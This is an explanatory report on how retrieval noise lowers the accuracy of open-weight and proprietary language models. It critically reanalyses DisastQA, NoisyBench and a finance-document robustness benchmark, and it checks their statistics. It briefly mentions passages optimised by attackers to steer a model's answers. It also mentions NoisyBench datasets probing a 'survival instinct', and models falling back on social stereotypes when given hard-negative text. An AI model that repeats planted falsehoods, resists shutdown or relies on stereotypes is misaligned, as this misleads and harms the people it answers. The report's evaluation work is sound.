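# How open-weight and proprietary language models lose accuracy when retrieved evidence is noisy

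## How models answer from retrieved documents, and what counts as noise

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and a language model then uses them to answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Without documents, a language model answers from what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. These don't contain information from after training or from an organisation's private files. With retrieval, the organisation can change the answers by changing the documents.

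The retrieved material is the weak point, because a search may return text that is off-topic, outdated or false, and the model receives all of it as input when it writes its answer. Researchers call such material retrieval noise, and they disagree about how much it matters. Some see a serious weakness hidden by good scores on clean tests, while others see a modest loss of accuracy that artificial tests exaggerate. They disagree partly because they include different material in their tests and measure the loss differently.

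### From the question to the answer

Suppose a resident of Hillford, an invented town, types into the council's website: "What time does the recycling centre close on Saturday?"

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the council's pages into passages, because a model can read only so much text at once. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service's account of the British government's chatbot, describes splitting pages by their headings. If a split puts "Saturday" in one Hillford passage and "4 pm" in the next, neither passage answers the question.

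An embedding model, which is separate from the model that writes answers, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings lie close together in that space. The system stores these vectors in a database. When the resident's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when both point the same way. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65 percent for similarity in meaning, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several words and scores 28 percent.

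The system fetches the *k* passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues set *k* at 5 or 10 in training; OpenAI returns up to 10 results by default and allows up to 50. Some systems sort the results again before using them. For instance, the Government Digital Service weights GOV.UK Chat's ranking towards more current and relevant types of page.

With *k* set to 5, Hillford's system retrieves the passage with this year's opening hours and four others that somewhat resemble the question. This is normal, because the search ranks passages by resemblance, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. The search also returns five passages even if the council has published only one useful one. An operator can set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns that a high minimum may also exclude useful text.

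Software now pastes the five passages into the prompt, which is the text the model reads, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the documents. The model answers, "The centre closes at 4 pm on Saturdays." If the passages had not settled the question, the right response would have been abstention, which means declining to answer. A partial answer is also possible. When GOV.UK holds no complete answer, the Government Digital Service has its chatbot give a partial one and point to the nearest guidance.

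### Open-weight and proprietary models

Any capable language model, open-weight or proprietary, can do the last step. An open-weight model, such as Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.1 8B, is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A proprietary model is available only through its developer's service or through licensed hosts. GOV.UK Chat, an application that runs on Amazon's cloud, uses proprietary models made by Anthropic.

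An organisation may have good reasons to run its own copy of a model. A hospital that does so need not send patient notes to another company. An emergency agency may want answers when its outside connection is down, and a firm may want to freeze one version so that earlier tests still apply to the system its staff use. Restrictions on the documents can also force the choice. Defra's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, a guidance page from the British environment department, tells staff that what they may use depends on a document's classification and where it is stored. An organisation that hosts its own model must supply the hardware and do its own testing, including of how the model copes with bad search results.

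### The kinds of noise

A gold passage contains the evidence for the correct answer. In the Hillford example, it reads: "From 1 April 2026 the recycling centre opens on Saturdays from 9 am to 4 pm." A distractor is a passage that is placed alongside the gold passage but does not support the correct answer. The table gives an invented example of each problem that can occur in the retrieved material.

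| Problem | What the Hillford search returns | How it can lead to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic text | "Knead the dough for ten minutes and leave it to rise." | It takes up space and may draw attention from the gold passage. |
| Hard negative | "Hillford library closes at 1 pm on Saturdays." | The town, the day and the form of the answer all fit; the building does not. |
| Outdated text | "Summer 2023: the recycling centre stays open until 6 pm on Saturdays." | The answer was once correct. |
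| Misleading passage | A forum post: "The recycling centre shuts at 2 pm on Saturdays." | It gives a direct and false answer to the very question. |
| Missing gold passage | Five passages on which materials the centre accepts | Nothing in them gives the closing time. |

The term "hard negative" comes from the training of search systems, where engineers collect passages that look right but are not and train the search model to distinguish them from correct ones. Several recent benchmarks, including *MUDDLE* (2026), use such passages to test the model that reads the search results. Better search does not eliminate them. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages from strong search systems distract models more than those from weak ones, which makes sense because a strong system's mistakes closely resemble correct results.

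Outdated text can also be misleading. If the 2023 page states its closing time as current, it affects the answer in the same way as the forum post. The old page is easier to catch, though, because it carries a date and a careful reader could prefer the newer one.

A missing gold passage differs from the other retrieval problems because it removes evidence rather than adding a distraction. If a question asks for a closing time and the five retrieved passages only discuss garden waste, the model must either abstain or answer from memory. A drop in accuracy after the gold passage is removed therefore measures the value of the evidence, not the harm caused by noise.

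Definitions of noise vary. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) defines it broadly as any retrieved content that misleads or that uses up budget without helping. *NOVA* (2026) makes finer distinctions, separating passages that contradict the correct answer, passages that are on topic but unhelpful, and passages that are off topic.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) sort damage to a document collection by whether it makes the text misleading or only uninformative. They reason that a model given misleading text has to reject what the document says to answer correctly, whereas a model given uninformative text can still fall back on what it learned in training. They also match each kind of damage to an everyday cause: fluent but false statements to stale or wrongly entered content, altered figures to typing and scanning errors, and direct contradictions to collections that draw on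 disagreeing sources.

Yang and colleagues call their fourth kind of noise "relevance poisoning". It replaces a document's content with filler on the same topic, to imitate the clutter that builds up when nobody prunes a collection. But clutter in a real collection usually appears alongside the useful page, and here the filler replaces that page, so the test is closer to a missing gold passage than to a distractor. Passages that an attacker has optimised to steer a model's answer are a separate security problem.

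### Three test conditions

To measure how much accuracy a model loses to noise, researchers ask it the same questions under different conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model has no documents and answers from memory. In the clean condition, the documents it is given or can search support the correct answer and contain no added noise. In the noisy condition, researchers add or substitute distractors or misleading passages. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a set of disaster-response questions, uses all three conditions, with four distractors beside the gold passage in the noisy one.

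The closed-book score helps interpret the other two. A model may answer correctly amid noise because it picked out the gold passage or because it could answer without the documents, and a high closed-book score makes the second explanation more likely. When accuracy with noisy documents falls below closed-book accuracy, the model would have done better with no documents.

Adding false documents to a collection is very different from substituting them for the true ones. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for models that search a document collection repeatedly before answering, adds a single false document to a clean collection, so all the true records remain available. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and also delivered its March shipments on time. The model has to join several records to find out, while the added document, a short trade review, directly names the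 wrong firm. In most of their conditions, Yang and colleagues instead restrict the search to one kind of damaged document, so the model cannot retrieve the intact versions. A model that fails in *DRNOISE* had access to the truth and did not use it, whereas a model that fails under this restriction may have had only its memory to check the false text against.

Testing of this kind became standard with the RGB benchmark. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built it from news stories to test noise robustness and three other abilities: declining to answer when no document helps, combining several documents, and resisting false ones. The noisy documents were hard negatives, such as reports on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature for a question about the 2022 prize. ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 96.33 percent with no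 noise to 76.00 percent when four of the five documents were noisy. RGB is still in use, but newer models do much better on its noise test. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) found no decline for GPT-4o-mini.

### Measuring the loss

If a model answers 99 percent of questions correctly in the clean condition and 96 percent in the noisy one, different ways of reporting that result can leave very different impressions.

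The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, in percentage points. When accuracy falls from 99 percent to 96 percent, the drop is 3 points. The relative drop divides those points by the clean accuracy, which gives 3 ÷ 99, or about 3 percent. The error ratio divides the noisy error rate by the clean error rate. Errors rise from 1 percent to 4 percent in this example, so the ratio is 4. A service that handles 1,000 questions a day would give 40 wrong answers instead of 10.

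The error ratio depends strongly on a model's accuracy in the clean condition. A model that falls from 60 to 57 percent accuracy loses 3 points, but its error rate rises only from 40 to 43 percent, a ratio of less than 1.1. When clean errors are very rare, the ratio becomes unstable. If a model makes 1 error in the clean condition and 4 in the noisy condition on a test of 100 questions, one more clean error would cut the ratio from 4 to 2.

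Relative drops can mislead readers who mistake them for percentage points. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise lowers scores by up to 80 percent. The largest drop was in a small open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell 26.1 points, from 32.4 to 6.3. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a proprietary model, fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Its relative drop was less than half as large, at 38.3 percent, but it lost more points, 29.8. The averages cover eleven datasets, only three of which test answering from documents. They are harmonic means, which very low scores pull down sharply, and the small model's score of 0.8 percent on one tool-use test accounts for most of the fall in its average.

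When a model gets a question wrong, these figures don't show whether it abstained, made something up or repeated the false document. False-answer adoption measures the last case. It is calculated from the questions the model answered correctly in the clean condition, as the percentage on which it gives the planted wrong answer under noise. If the imaginary model above got 99 of 100 questions right in the clean condition and repeated the planted answer on 2 of those 99 under noise, its false-answer adoption would be about 2 percent.

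This measure can reveal errors that a small drop in accuracy hides. *DRNOISE*, which calls it "conditional deference", reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 13.0 percent of the tasks in the clean condition and 5.7 percent in the noisy one. The drop of 7.3 points looks mild because the model had little accuracy to lose. On the tasks it had solved in the clean condition, it gave the planted answer 61.3 percent of the time in the noisy one. That percentage is rough because there were only about 13 such tasks in each run of 100.

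## What the disaster-response benchmark found

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on the same DisastQA questions in closed-book, clean and noisy conditions, which makes the benchmark a useful first measure of the loss. They concluded that recent open-weight models come close to proprietary ones on clean evidence, but that "performance degrades sharply under realistic noise". Their scores support the claim about clean evidence. It is harder to judge whether the drop under noise is sharp, because most models' multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, but many models made several times as many errors.

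The benchmark appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and Chen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The scores below come from the preprint.

### From search queries to test questions

Chen and colleagues drew their material from *DisastIR*, a benchmark for search systems by Yin, Dong and colleagues. It contains 9,600 queries about disasters and more than 1.3 million query-passage pairs, labelled from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). Chen and colleagues took 5,740 pairs labelled 3 and sampled 3,000 of them, spread evenly over eight types of disaster, including extreme weather, disease, technological accidents and extraterrestrial hazards. Each type has 250 multiple-choice and 125 open-ended questions.

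Many queries were only keywords, such as "earthquake bridge collapse", so a language model rewrote each one as a full question that its passage answers. For the multiple-choice test, the model also drafted one correct option and made three wrong ones by changing a date, place, magnitude or other detail. About a quarter of these drafts had wrong options too easy to rule out. Disaster researchers then revised 45 percent of the wrong options and 35 percent of the questions, and two of them checked each item to confirm that exactly one option was correct.

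Models can still answer most of the questions in the finished benchmark without documents. In the closed-book condition, GPT-5.2 got 93.14 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, and 12 of the 16 open-weight models scored above 80 percent, where blind guessing would give 25 percent. For example, one question asks how local governments could better manage floodplains under the American flood insurance programme. The right answer is to make the local ordinance count cumulative damage to a building. A reader can reject one of the wrong options, tax breaks for development in flood-prone areas, without seeing a passage.

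(GPT-5.2's 93.14 percent and Gemini-3 Pro's 92.19 percent do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 2,000. The breakdown by disaster type gives 1,863 and 1,844 right answers, or 93.15 and 92.20 percent, so this looks like a rounding slip and doesn't affect the results.)

Human experts also answered a sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with the answer key on 954. GPT-5.2 agreed with the key at a higher rate, even when the evidence was noisy. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the experts could see the passages, or what happened to the 46 questions where the experts disagreed with the key. If some of those questions stayed in the test with a debatable key, a few of the models' errors may be defensible.

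### The noisy condition

For each question, Chen and colleagues added four distractors to the gold passage and shuffled the five. Where the collection allowed, one distractor was highly relevant, one moderately relevant, one weakly relevant and one irrelevant, so a typical set combines hard negatives with off-topic text. The team did not plant false answers, so DisastQA is of little use for testing how models handle misleading passages.

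The highly relevant distractors are labelled by how well they match the original search query, and Chen and colleagues do not report checking them against the rewritten questions. Some may therefore contain the correct answer too, which would make the question easier. Others may reasonably support an option that the answer key marks as wrong.

In three published examples, a model answered correctly with the gold passage alone but incorrectly when distractors were added. One question asks what visibility range the World Meteorological Organization uses to define blowing dust. The gold passage gives 1 to 10 kilometres, while a distractor describes reduced visibility in the desert climate of El Paso. On this question and another about the spread of volcanic ash, the model chose the same wrong option with distractors as it had with no documents, so the distractors seem to have kept it from using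 the gold passage. On the third question, about a virus in farmed shrimp, the model chose one wrong option with no documents and a different one with distractors.

The instructions also changed between conditions. In the clean condition, the multiple-choice prompt requires only a letter. In the noisy condition, it says that some passages may be irrelevant and requires the model to name the passage it used before giving the letter. The warning may help, but a small model may have trouble with the two-part answer. The open-ended prompt is stricter. It requires the model to select only one of the five passages and answer from it, so a wrong selection can ruin the whole answer. The measured losses therefore include the effects of both the instructions and the distractors.

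Every noisy set in DisastQA contains the gold passage, so the benchmark measures only how well a model uses evidence that the search has already found. An emergency agency whose search often misses the right page should expect larger accuracy losses than these.

### Multiple choice: small drops, many more errors

The table gives results for five of the 20 models. Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-7B are open-weight, and the others are proprietary.

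| Model | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Wrong answers out of 2,000, clean to noisy | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.14 | 99.65 | 96.70 | 7 to 66 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.05 | 99.35 | 96.25 | 13 to 75 | 5.8 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 92.19 | 96.70 | 95.35 | 66 to 93 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.65 | 99.65 | 96.25 | 7 to 75 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 80.25 | 98.05 | 89.75 | 39 to 205 | 5.3 |

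GPT-5.2 lost 2.95 percentage points of accuracy when the evidence was noisy. It answered 7 of 2,000 questions wrong with clean evidence (0.35 percent) and 66 wrong with noisy evidence (3.30 percent), more than nine times as many. Qwen-3-8B also got 7 wrong with clean evidence, and 75 with noisy evidence.

The other models follow much the same pattern. The median accuracy drop across all 20 is 3.6 points, and 16 models lost between 3 and 6 points. Gemini-3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost less than 3, and AceMath-1.5B lost 6.05. Gemma-7B is the outlier, with a drop of 8.30 points. Noise at least quadrupled the number of errors for 13 of the 20 models.

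These error ratios are unstable because the models made very few errors in the clean condition. Twelve models have clean scores between 98.60 and 99.65 percent, so the best and worst of them are only 21 questions apart. Qwen-3-8B's overall score implies 7 wrong answers in the clean condition, which gives an error ratio of 10.7, but its scores for the eight disaster types imply 3, which would give a ratio of 25. Both sets of scores imply 75 wrong answers in the noisy condition, so the noisy error rate of 3.75 percent is more reliable than the ratio.

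Chen and colleagues credit Gemini-3 Pro with the strongest relative robustness because it had the smallest drop, 1.35 points. The drop was small partly because the model had already made 66 errors with the gold passage alone, as many as GPT-5.2 made with noisy evidence. Gemini-3 Pro's noisy score was the tenth best of the 20, behind seven open-weight models. Qwen-3-0.6B, the smallest model in the test, had almost the same error ratio as Gemini-3 Pro but got 342 questions wrong in the noisy condition.

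On the multiple-choice test, every model did better with noisy evidence than with none. GPT-5.2 got 137 questions wrong from memory and 66 with the five passages, four of which were distractors. Qwen-3-8B's errors fell from 227 to 75. With the gold passage alone, GPT-5.2 would have made 130 fewer errors than from memory, but the distractors added 59 errors, cancelling 45 percent of that benefit. For Qwen-3-8B, they cancelled 31 percent.

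The test is also easier than it looks, because the high closed-book scores mean that models could answer many of the questions from memory. The published totals do not show which questions each model got wrong in each condition, so we cannot tell how noise affected the questions for which a model needed the documents. If all 66 of GPT-5.2's errors with noisy evidence were among the 137 questions it could not answer from memory, it failed on 48 percent of the questions where it needed retrieval. The true figure is probably lower, because distractors can also cause errors on questions the model could answer from memory.

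On multiple-choice questions, errors rise sharply for the strongest models, but "sharply" exaggerates the fall in accuracy. Most models keep most of the benefit of retrieval.

### Open-ended answers and keypoint coverage

The open-ended questions are more realistic than the multiple-choice ones, since people in an emergency rarely have four options to choose from. They ask for explanations, and their reference answers average about 103 tokens and often contain several separate facts. To score the models' answers, Chen and colleagues divided each reference answer into keypoints, the smallest statements that a scorer can check separately, with an average of 4.4 per answer.

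Keypoint coverage is the number of keypoints present in a model's answer divided by the number in the reference answer. In the paper's example, a wildfire burned 48,000 acres, forced 15,000 residents to evacuate and made the air hazardous for three days. The reference answer has one keypoint for each of these three facts. A model that wrote only that the fire "forced large-scale evacuations in nearby communities" covered one of them, so its answer scores 1 ÷ 3, or 33 percent. A model's overall coverage is its average over all the questions.

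Human graders did this scoring for 200 of the 1,000 open-ended questions, 25 from each disaster type, and accepted any wording that conveyed the fact. With 20 models and three conditions, they scored 12,000 answers. The prompts limited answers to about 50 words for an easy question and 150 for a hard one, so that a model could not raise its score by writing at length.

Automatic word-overlap scores would have missed some of the loss. ROUGE-L, one such score, measures the longest sequence of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with the reference. GPT-5.2's ROUGE-L score rose slightly when the evidence was noisy, from 0.286 to 0.294, while its keypoint coverage fell. Keypoint coverage, however, counts only the facts that an answer includes and does not penalize false statements. An answer with all the right facts and one dangerous error, perhaps copied from a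 distractor, would score 100 percent.

| Model | Closed-book coverage (%) | Clean coverage (%) | Noisy coverage (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1 | 94.6 | 93.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 84.7 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.1 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 72.9 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 20.0 |

Losses from noise are generally larger here than on multiple choice. Qwen-3-8B nearly matched GPT-5.2 on clean evidence but was 6.4 points behind it on noisy evidence. Gemma-7B lost 20 points and scored lower than it did with no documents. Gemini-1.5 Pro, a proprietary model, was the only other model to do worse with noisy documents than with none, scoring 84.0 with them and 84.5 without.

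Both of these results are doubtful. Chen and colleagues also report coverage at four levels of difficulty, and an overall average can't be lower than all four of those scores. Yet Gemma-7B's overall noisy coverage is 69.7 percent, while its scores by difficulty run from 77.1 to 86.4. Seven other models, including GPT-4o, have the same problem in their noisy coverage. The scores by difficulty may come from a different sample of answers, or one set of numbers may be wrong. Chen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

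If the 200 scored questions have the same mix of difficulty as the full 1,000, the results can be roughly corrected by weighting the scores at each difficulty level to match that mix. Gemma-7B's coverage then comes to about 92.1 percent with clean evidence and 84.0 percent with noisy evidence. Its drop shrinks from 20 points to 8, and its noisy coverage is almost 10 points above its closed-book coverage. Gemini-1.5 Pro's noisy coverage comes to about 88.8 percent, also above its closed-book coverage. This benchmark therefore provides only weak evidence that noise can leave a model worse off than having no documents.

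More of the gap between Qwen-3-8B and GPT-5.2 remains under the same calculation. Qwen-3-8B lost about 4.4 points and GPT-5.2 about 1.6, a smaller difference than the headline scores suggest but in the same direction.

### Where open-weight models fall behind

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models almost disappears when the models have the gold passage and only need to choose an option. Qwen-3-8B equalled GPT-5.2 on clean evidence. With noise added, it made 9 more errors than GPT-5.2 in 2,000 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the same number as GPT-4o. Noise lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points for the four proprietary models and 4.4 points for the 16 open-weight models. Gemma-7B and a few very small models account for much of that difference.

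In the closed-book condition, where models received no documents, all four proprietary models scored higher than all 16 open-weight ones, though on multiple choice Gemini-1.5 Pro beat Qwen-3-8B by only 0.3 points. On open-ended questions, the weakest proprietary model covered 83.7 percent of the keypoints and the best open-weight model covered 79.1 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater knowledge that proprietary models acquire in training. That knowledge can also help when the retrieved evidence is noisy.

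Proprietary models also tend to lose less on open-ended answers when the evidence is noisy, but the pattern is less consistent. GPT-5.2 dropped only 1.1 points. The open-weight Qwen-3-8B dropped 6.9, not far from GPT-4o's 5.6 and Gemini-3 Pro's 5.0. Yi-6B, also open-weight, dropped only 1.8, though from a lower clean score of 86.5. The reported average drops are 5.7 points for the proprietary models and 7.3 for the open-weight ones. Given the faults in the noisy coverage figures, a difference of that size is weak evidence for a general weakness in open-weight models.

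The choice of models also makes it harder to draw a general conclusion. The open-weight models have between 0.6 and about 8.5 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues chose this range because models of around 7 billion parameters are a standard choice where computing resources are limited, as they may be in a disaster. The benchmark therefore compares small open-weight models with proprietary models that are probably much larger, though their sizes are undisclosed. If Qwen-3-8B does worse than GPT-5.2, the cause may be its size rather than its open weights. Studies that include larger open-weight models can separate the two effects.

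Within the Qwen-3 family, the noisy multiple-choice score rose from 82.90 percent with 0.6 billion parameters to 96.00 percent with 4 billion, but only to 96.25 percent with 8 billion. Size alone did not determine accuracy. Gemma-7B has slightly more parameters than Qwen-3-8B but made almost three times as many errors with noisy evidence.

Some of the open-weight models were also old by the time of the test, and one has a misleading name. The model that Chen and colleagues call "DeepSeek-v3-7B" is, according to their appendix, deepseek-llm-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. DeepSeek-V3 is a far larger and later system, so the score of 94.35 percent amid noise does not measure its performance. Hunyuan-7B answered 57.00 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly from memory, while the smaller Hunyuan-4B answered 81.95 percent correctly. Such a large gap in favor of the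 smaller model suggests a problem in how the team ran Hunyuan-7B or read its answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that small models perform worst when an answer requires many facts. On the hardest questions, which have eight or more keypoints, Qwen-3-8B's clean coverage was 87.5 percent, compared with 94.2 percent on the easiest. But only 26 of the 1,000 open-ended questions are at the hardest level, which would put about five in the sample of 200 that people scored. With five questions, missing half the keypoints in a single answer lowers the score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues call the results for this level exploratory, but they also describe the downward trend as a robust signal.

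Scores on the hardest questions do not follow a clear trend. Two of the small open-weight models, Yi-6B and the misnamed DeepSeek model, had perfect coverage with clean evidence. Llama-3-8B scored 83.0 percent with the gold passage alone and 100 percent with four distractors added. Chen and colleagues list Gemini-3 Pro among the models that maintain their performance on complex questions, but its score fell from 100 percent to 75.0 percent when noise was added, close to Qwen-3-8B's 74.2 percent.

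## The view that clean scores hide a serious weakness

Researchers who see a serious weakness in these systems object first to how clean tests get their evidence. In DisastQA, the clean condition supplies one passage that an earlier project had labelled as highly relevant. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) took its clean passages from a Wikipedia search that combined the question and the correct answer in the query. A deployed system can't do this because it doesn't have the answer yet. Hillford's website has only the resident's question to search with, and what comes back, as *MUDDLE* puts it, "is rarely clean".

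On this view, a clean score measures how well a model uses a page that someone has already found for it, but an operator needs to know how well the model answers from whatever the search returns.

The second complaint is that clean scores are a poor guide to choosing a model. DisastQA offers some support for this: on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, Gemma-7B made 32 more errors than Qwen-3-8B when the evidence was clean and 130 more when it was noisy. An agency might reasonably ignore the smaller gap if Gemma-7B suited it in other ways.

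Lee and colleagues make the fullest case for this position. They argue that "sanitized" benchmarks misrepresent what models can do, and they call the effect of noise catastrophic. They also report that giving a model tools raised its scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones, so a developer who tested only on clean inputs would choose the system that does worse on noisy ones.

### How NoisyBench adds noise

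Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 existing datasets in four groups. SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue test answering from documents. Three more datasets test reasoning in logic, mathematics and science. In the group labelled "alignment", two datasets test whether a model shows self-awareness or a survival instinct, and BBQ tests whether it relies on social stereotypes. The last two datasets test tool use in customer service for a shop and an airline.

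Lee and colleagues ran seven models from 2025, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash are proprietary, and the other five are open-weight. Each model faced 2,766 examples in each of four settings:

- no distractor;
- random documents, 100 of them sampled from a Wikipedia-based test set;
- random chat history, sampled from real conversations between other people and a chatbot;
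- hard negatives, chosen or written to suit the task.

The added text comes before the question and usually exceeds 12,000 tokens, so noisy examples are also very long. To test whether length alone explained the losses, the team mixed different kinds of noise while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures lowered scores more than any single kind did, which shows that the content of the noise matters. Because all of these inputs were long, the test doesn't show how much length alone lowers scores.

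Lee and colleagues reused the original benchmarks' hard negatives for the three document datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write new ones for the other eight. They asked the model for a long text that "makes the problem harder without changing the correct answer", and suggested echoing surface details and typical mistakes.

A language model then checked each text twice, first for whether it fitted the question and left the right answer unchanged, and then for whether it gave the answer away. The checks removed only 2.7 percent of the samples, but this is weak evidence of quality because the checking prompts seem to have been written for a different task. They use the term "incorrect option" for the distractor and include checks such as whether it is a date when the answer is a date. This makes sense for a multiple-choice option but not for a document thousands of words long.

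### What the 80 percent measures

Lee and colleagues report average drops in accuracy ranging from 7.6 percent, for Gemini-2.5-Flash with random documents, to 80.6 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. The abstract of the version they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also gives "up to 80%".

The size of the largest drop depends heavily on the type of average. The table shows the published averages next to ordinary ones calculated from the same 11 scores.

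| Model | Published average, clean to hard negatives | Fall (%) | Ordinary average, clean to hard negatives | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 to 48.0 | 38.3 | 80.2 to 57.0 | 28.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 to 45.6 | 35.4 | 73.3 to 54.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 to 47.6 | 34.2 | 75.8 to 57.1 | 24.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 to 50.2 | 30.3 | 75.4 to 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 to 35.0 | 40.5 | 63.5 to 40.5 | 36.3 |
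| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 to 32.7 | 43.9 | 62.7 to 40.3 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 to 6.3 | 80.6 | 48.5 to 26.8 | 44.7 |

Lee and colleagues published harmonic means. A harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, where the reciprocal of a score is 1 divided by that score. A very low score has a much larger reciprocal than a high one, so it pulls the harmonic mean down. For scores of 60 and 1, the ordinary mean is 30.5 and the harmonic mean is about 2.

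The small DeepSeek model scored 0.8 with hard negatives on the shop's customer-service test. The reciprocal of that score is 1.25, which is 72 percent of the 1.74 total for all 11 scores. A score of 2.0 on this test would have raised the model's harmonic mean from 6.3 to 11.1. Excluding the test, the fall is from 41.5 to 20.3, or 51 percent.

A harmonic mean is a defensible choice for someone who needs one model for every task and wants to penalise it severely for failing at any of them, but it is a poor measure of how much accuracy a model typically loses.

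The scores aren't plain accuracy either. Most of the datasets use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, with *k* usually set to 8 where the original benchmark didn't specify it. Someone who asks Hillford's website a question gets one attempt. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its pass@8 is 99.6 percent. If noise cuts that chance to 20 percent, pass@8 falls to 83.2 percent, and a further cut to 5 percent lowers it to 33.7 percent. Pass@8 can therefore make a loss of accuracy look smaller or larger than it is, depending on how accurate the model was to begin with.

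Lee and colleagues also report two different sets of scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B without explaining the difference. With hard negatives, the model's ordinary average is 40.5 in the main table but 50.3 in a later table on training methods, which gives its scores before any extra training. On MultihopRAG alone, the scores are 28.0 and 61.0. Using the higher set would reduce the model's fall from 36 percent to 21 percent.

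Even after the correction, every model loses between 15 and 24 points on the ordinary average with hard negatives. The loss is even larger on the three document datasets, which bear most directly on retrieval. Averaged over all seven models, scores on these datasets fall from 69.3 with no distractor to 61.7 with random documents and 40.0 with hard negatives. Using the later table's scores for the two Qwen3 models raises the last figure only to 42.7. But Lee and colleagues don't say whether the gold passages always stay in the input, and if some were missing, part of this fall would come from lost evidence.

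The claim about rankings is only partly right. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest ordinary average with no distractor, but gpt-oss-120b led with hard negatives, 59.8 to 57.0. The reversal came entirely from the document datasets, since Gemini-2.5-Pro stayed slightly ahead on the other eight. The three weakest models kept their order. Someone relying on clean scores would have identified the strong group correctly but might have picked the wrong model within it.

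Lee and colleagues also wrongly attribute two large drops in BBQ scores to random text. They cite Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 93.0 to 33.7 as evidence that random text is enough to make models misbehave, but their table lists both lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

### Changed documents in finance, economics and policy

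The Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation, a separate benchmark, supports the same position with material closer to office work. In *Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that general-knowledge tests make models look better than they are, because a model can often answer from memory. They used company filings, economic surveys of countries and reports on American housing programmes, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The total is 400 documents according to the abstract, though other counts in the paper go as high as 527.

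Software generated 48,322 questions from these documents. GPT-4.1 extracted facts that relate two things, such as a country that implemented free public transport. The software then combined linked facts into questions that need more than one passage to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each question and answer, and the team kept those that scored above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. The experiments used about 6,000 of the questions.

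The definition of robustness depends on what the model knows. If the model can answer a question without documents, it should still answer correctly whatever documents it receives. If it can't, it should answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and otherwise reply "no such info". The final score is the share of responses that meet this standard.

Zeng and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. In the first test, they kept the gold passage but altered the question with typing errors, synonyms, new grammar or irrelevant details. In the second, they kept the question but altered the passage, either deleting the answer or translating the text into another language and back to change its wording. In the Hillford example, deleting the answer would mean cutting the closing time from the page about the recycling centre. In the third, three embedding models each searched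 the collection, and the answering model received the top three passages from each search.

| Model | Changed questions (%) | Changed documents (%) | Real search results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.7 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6 | 49.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.1 | 46.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |

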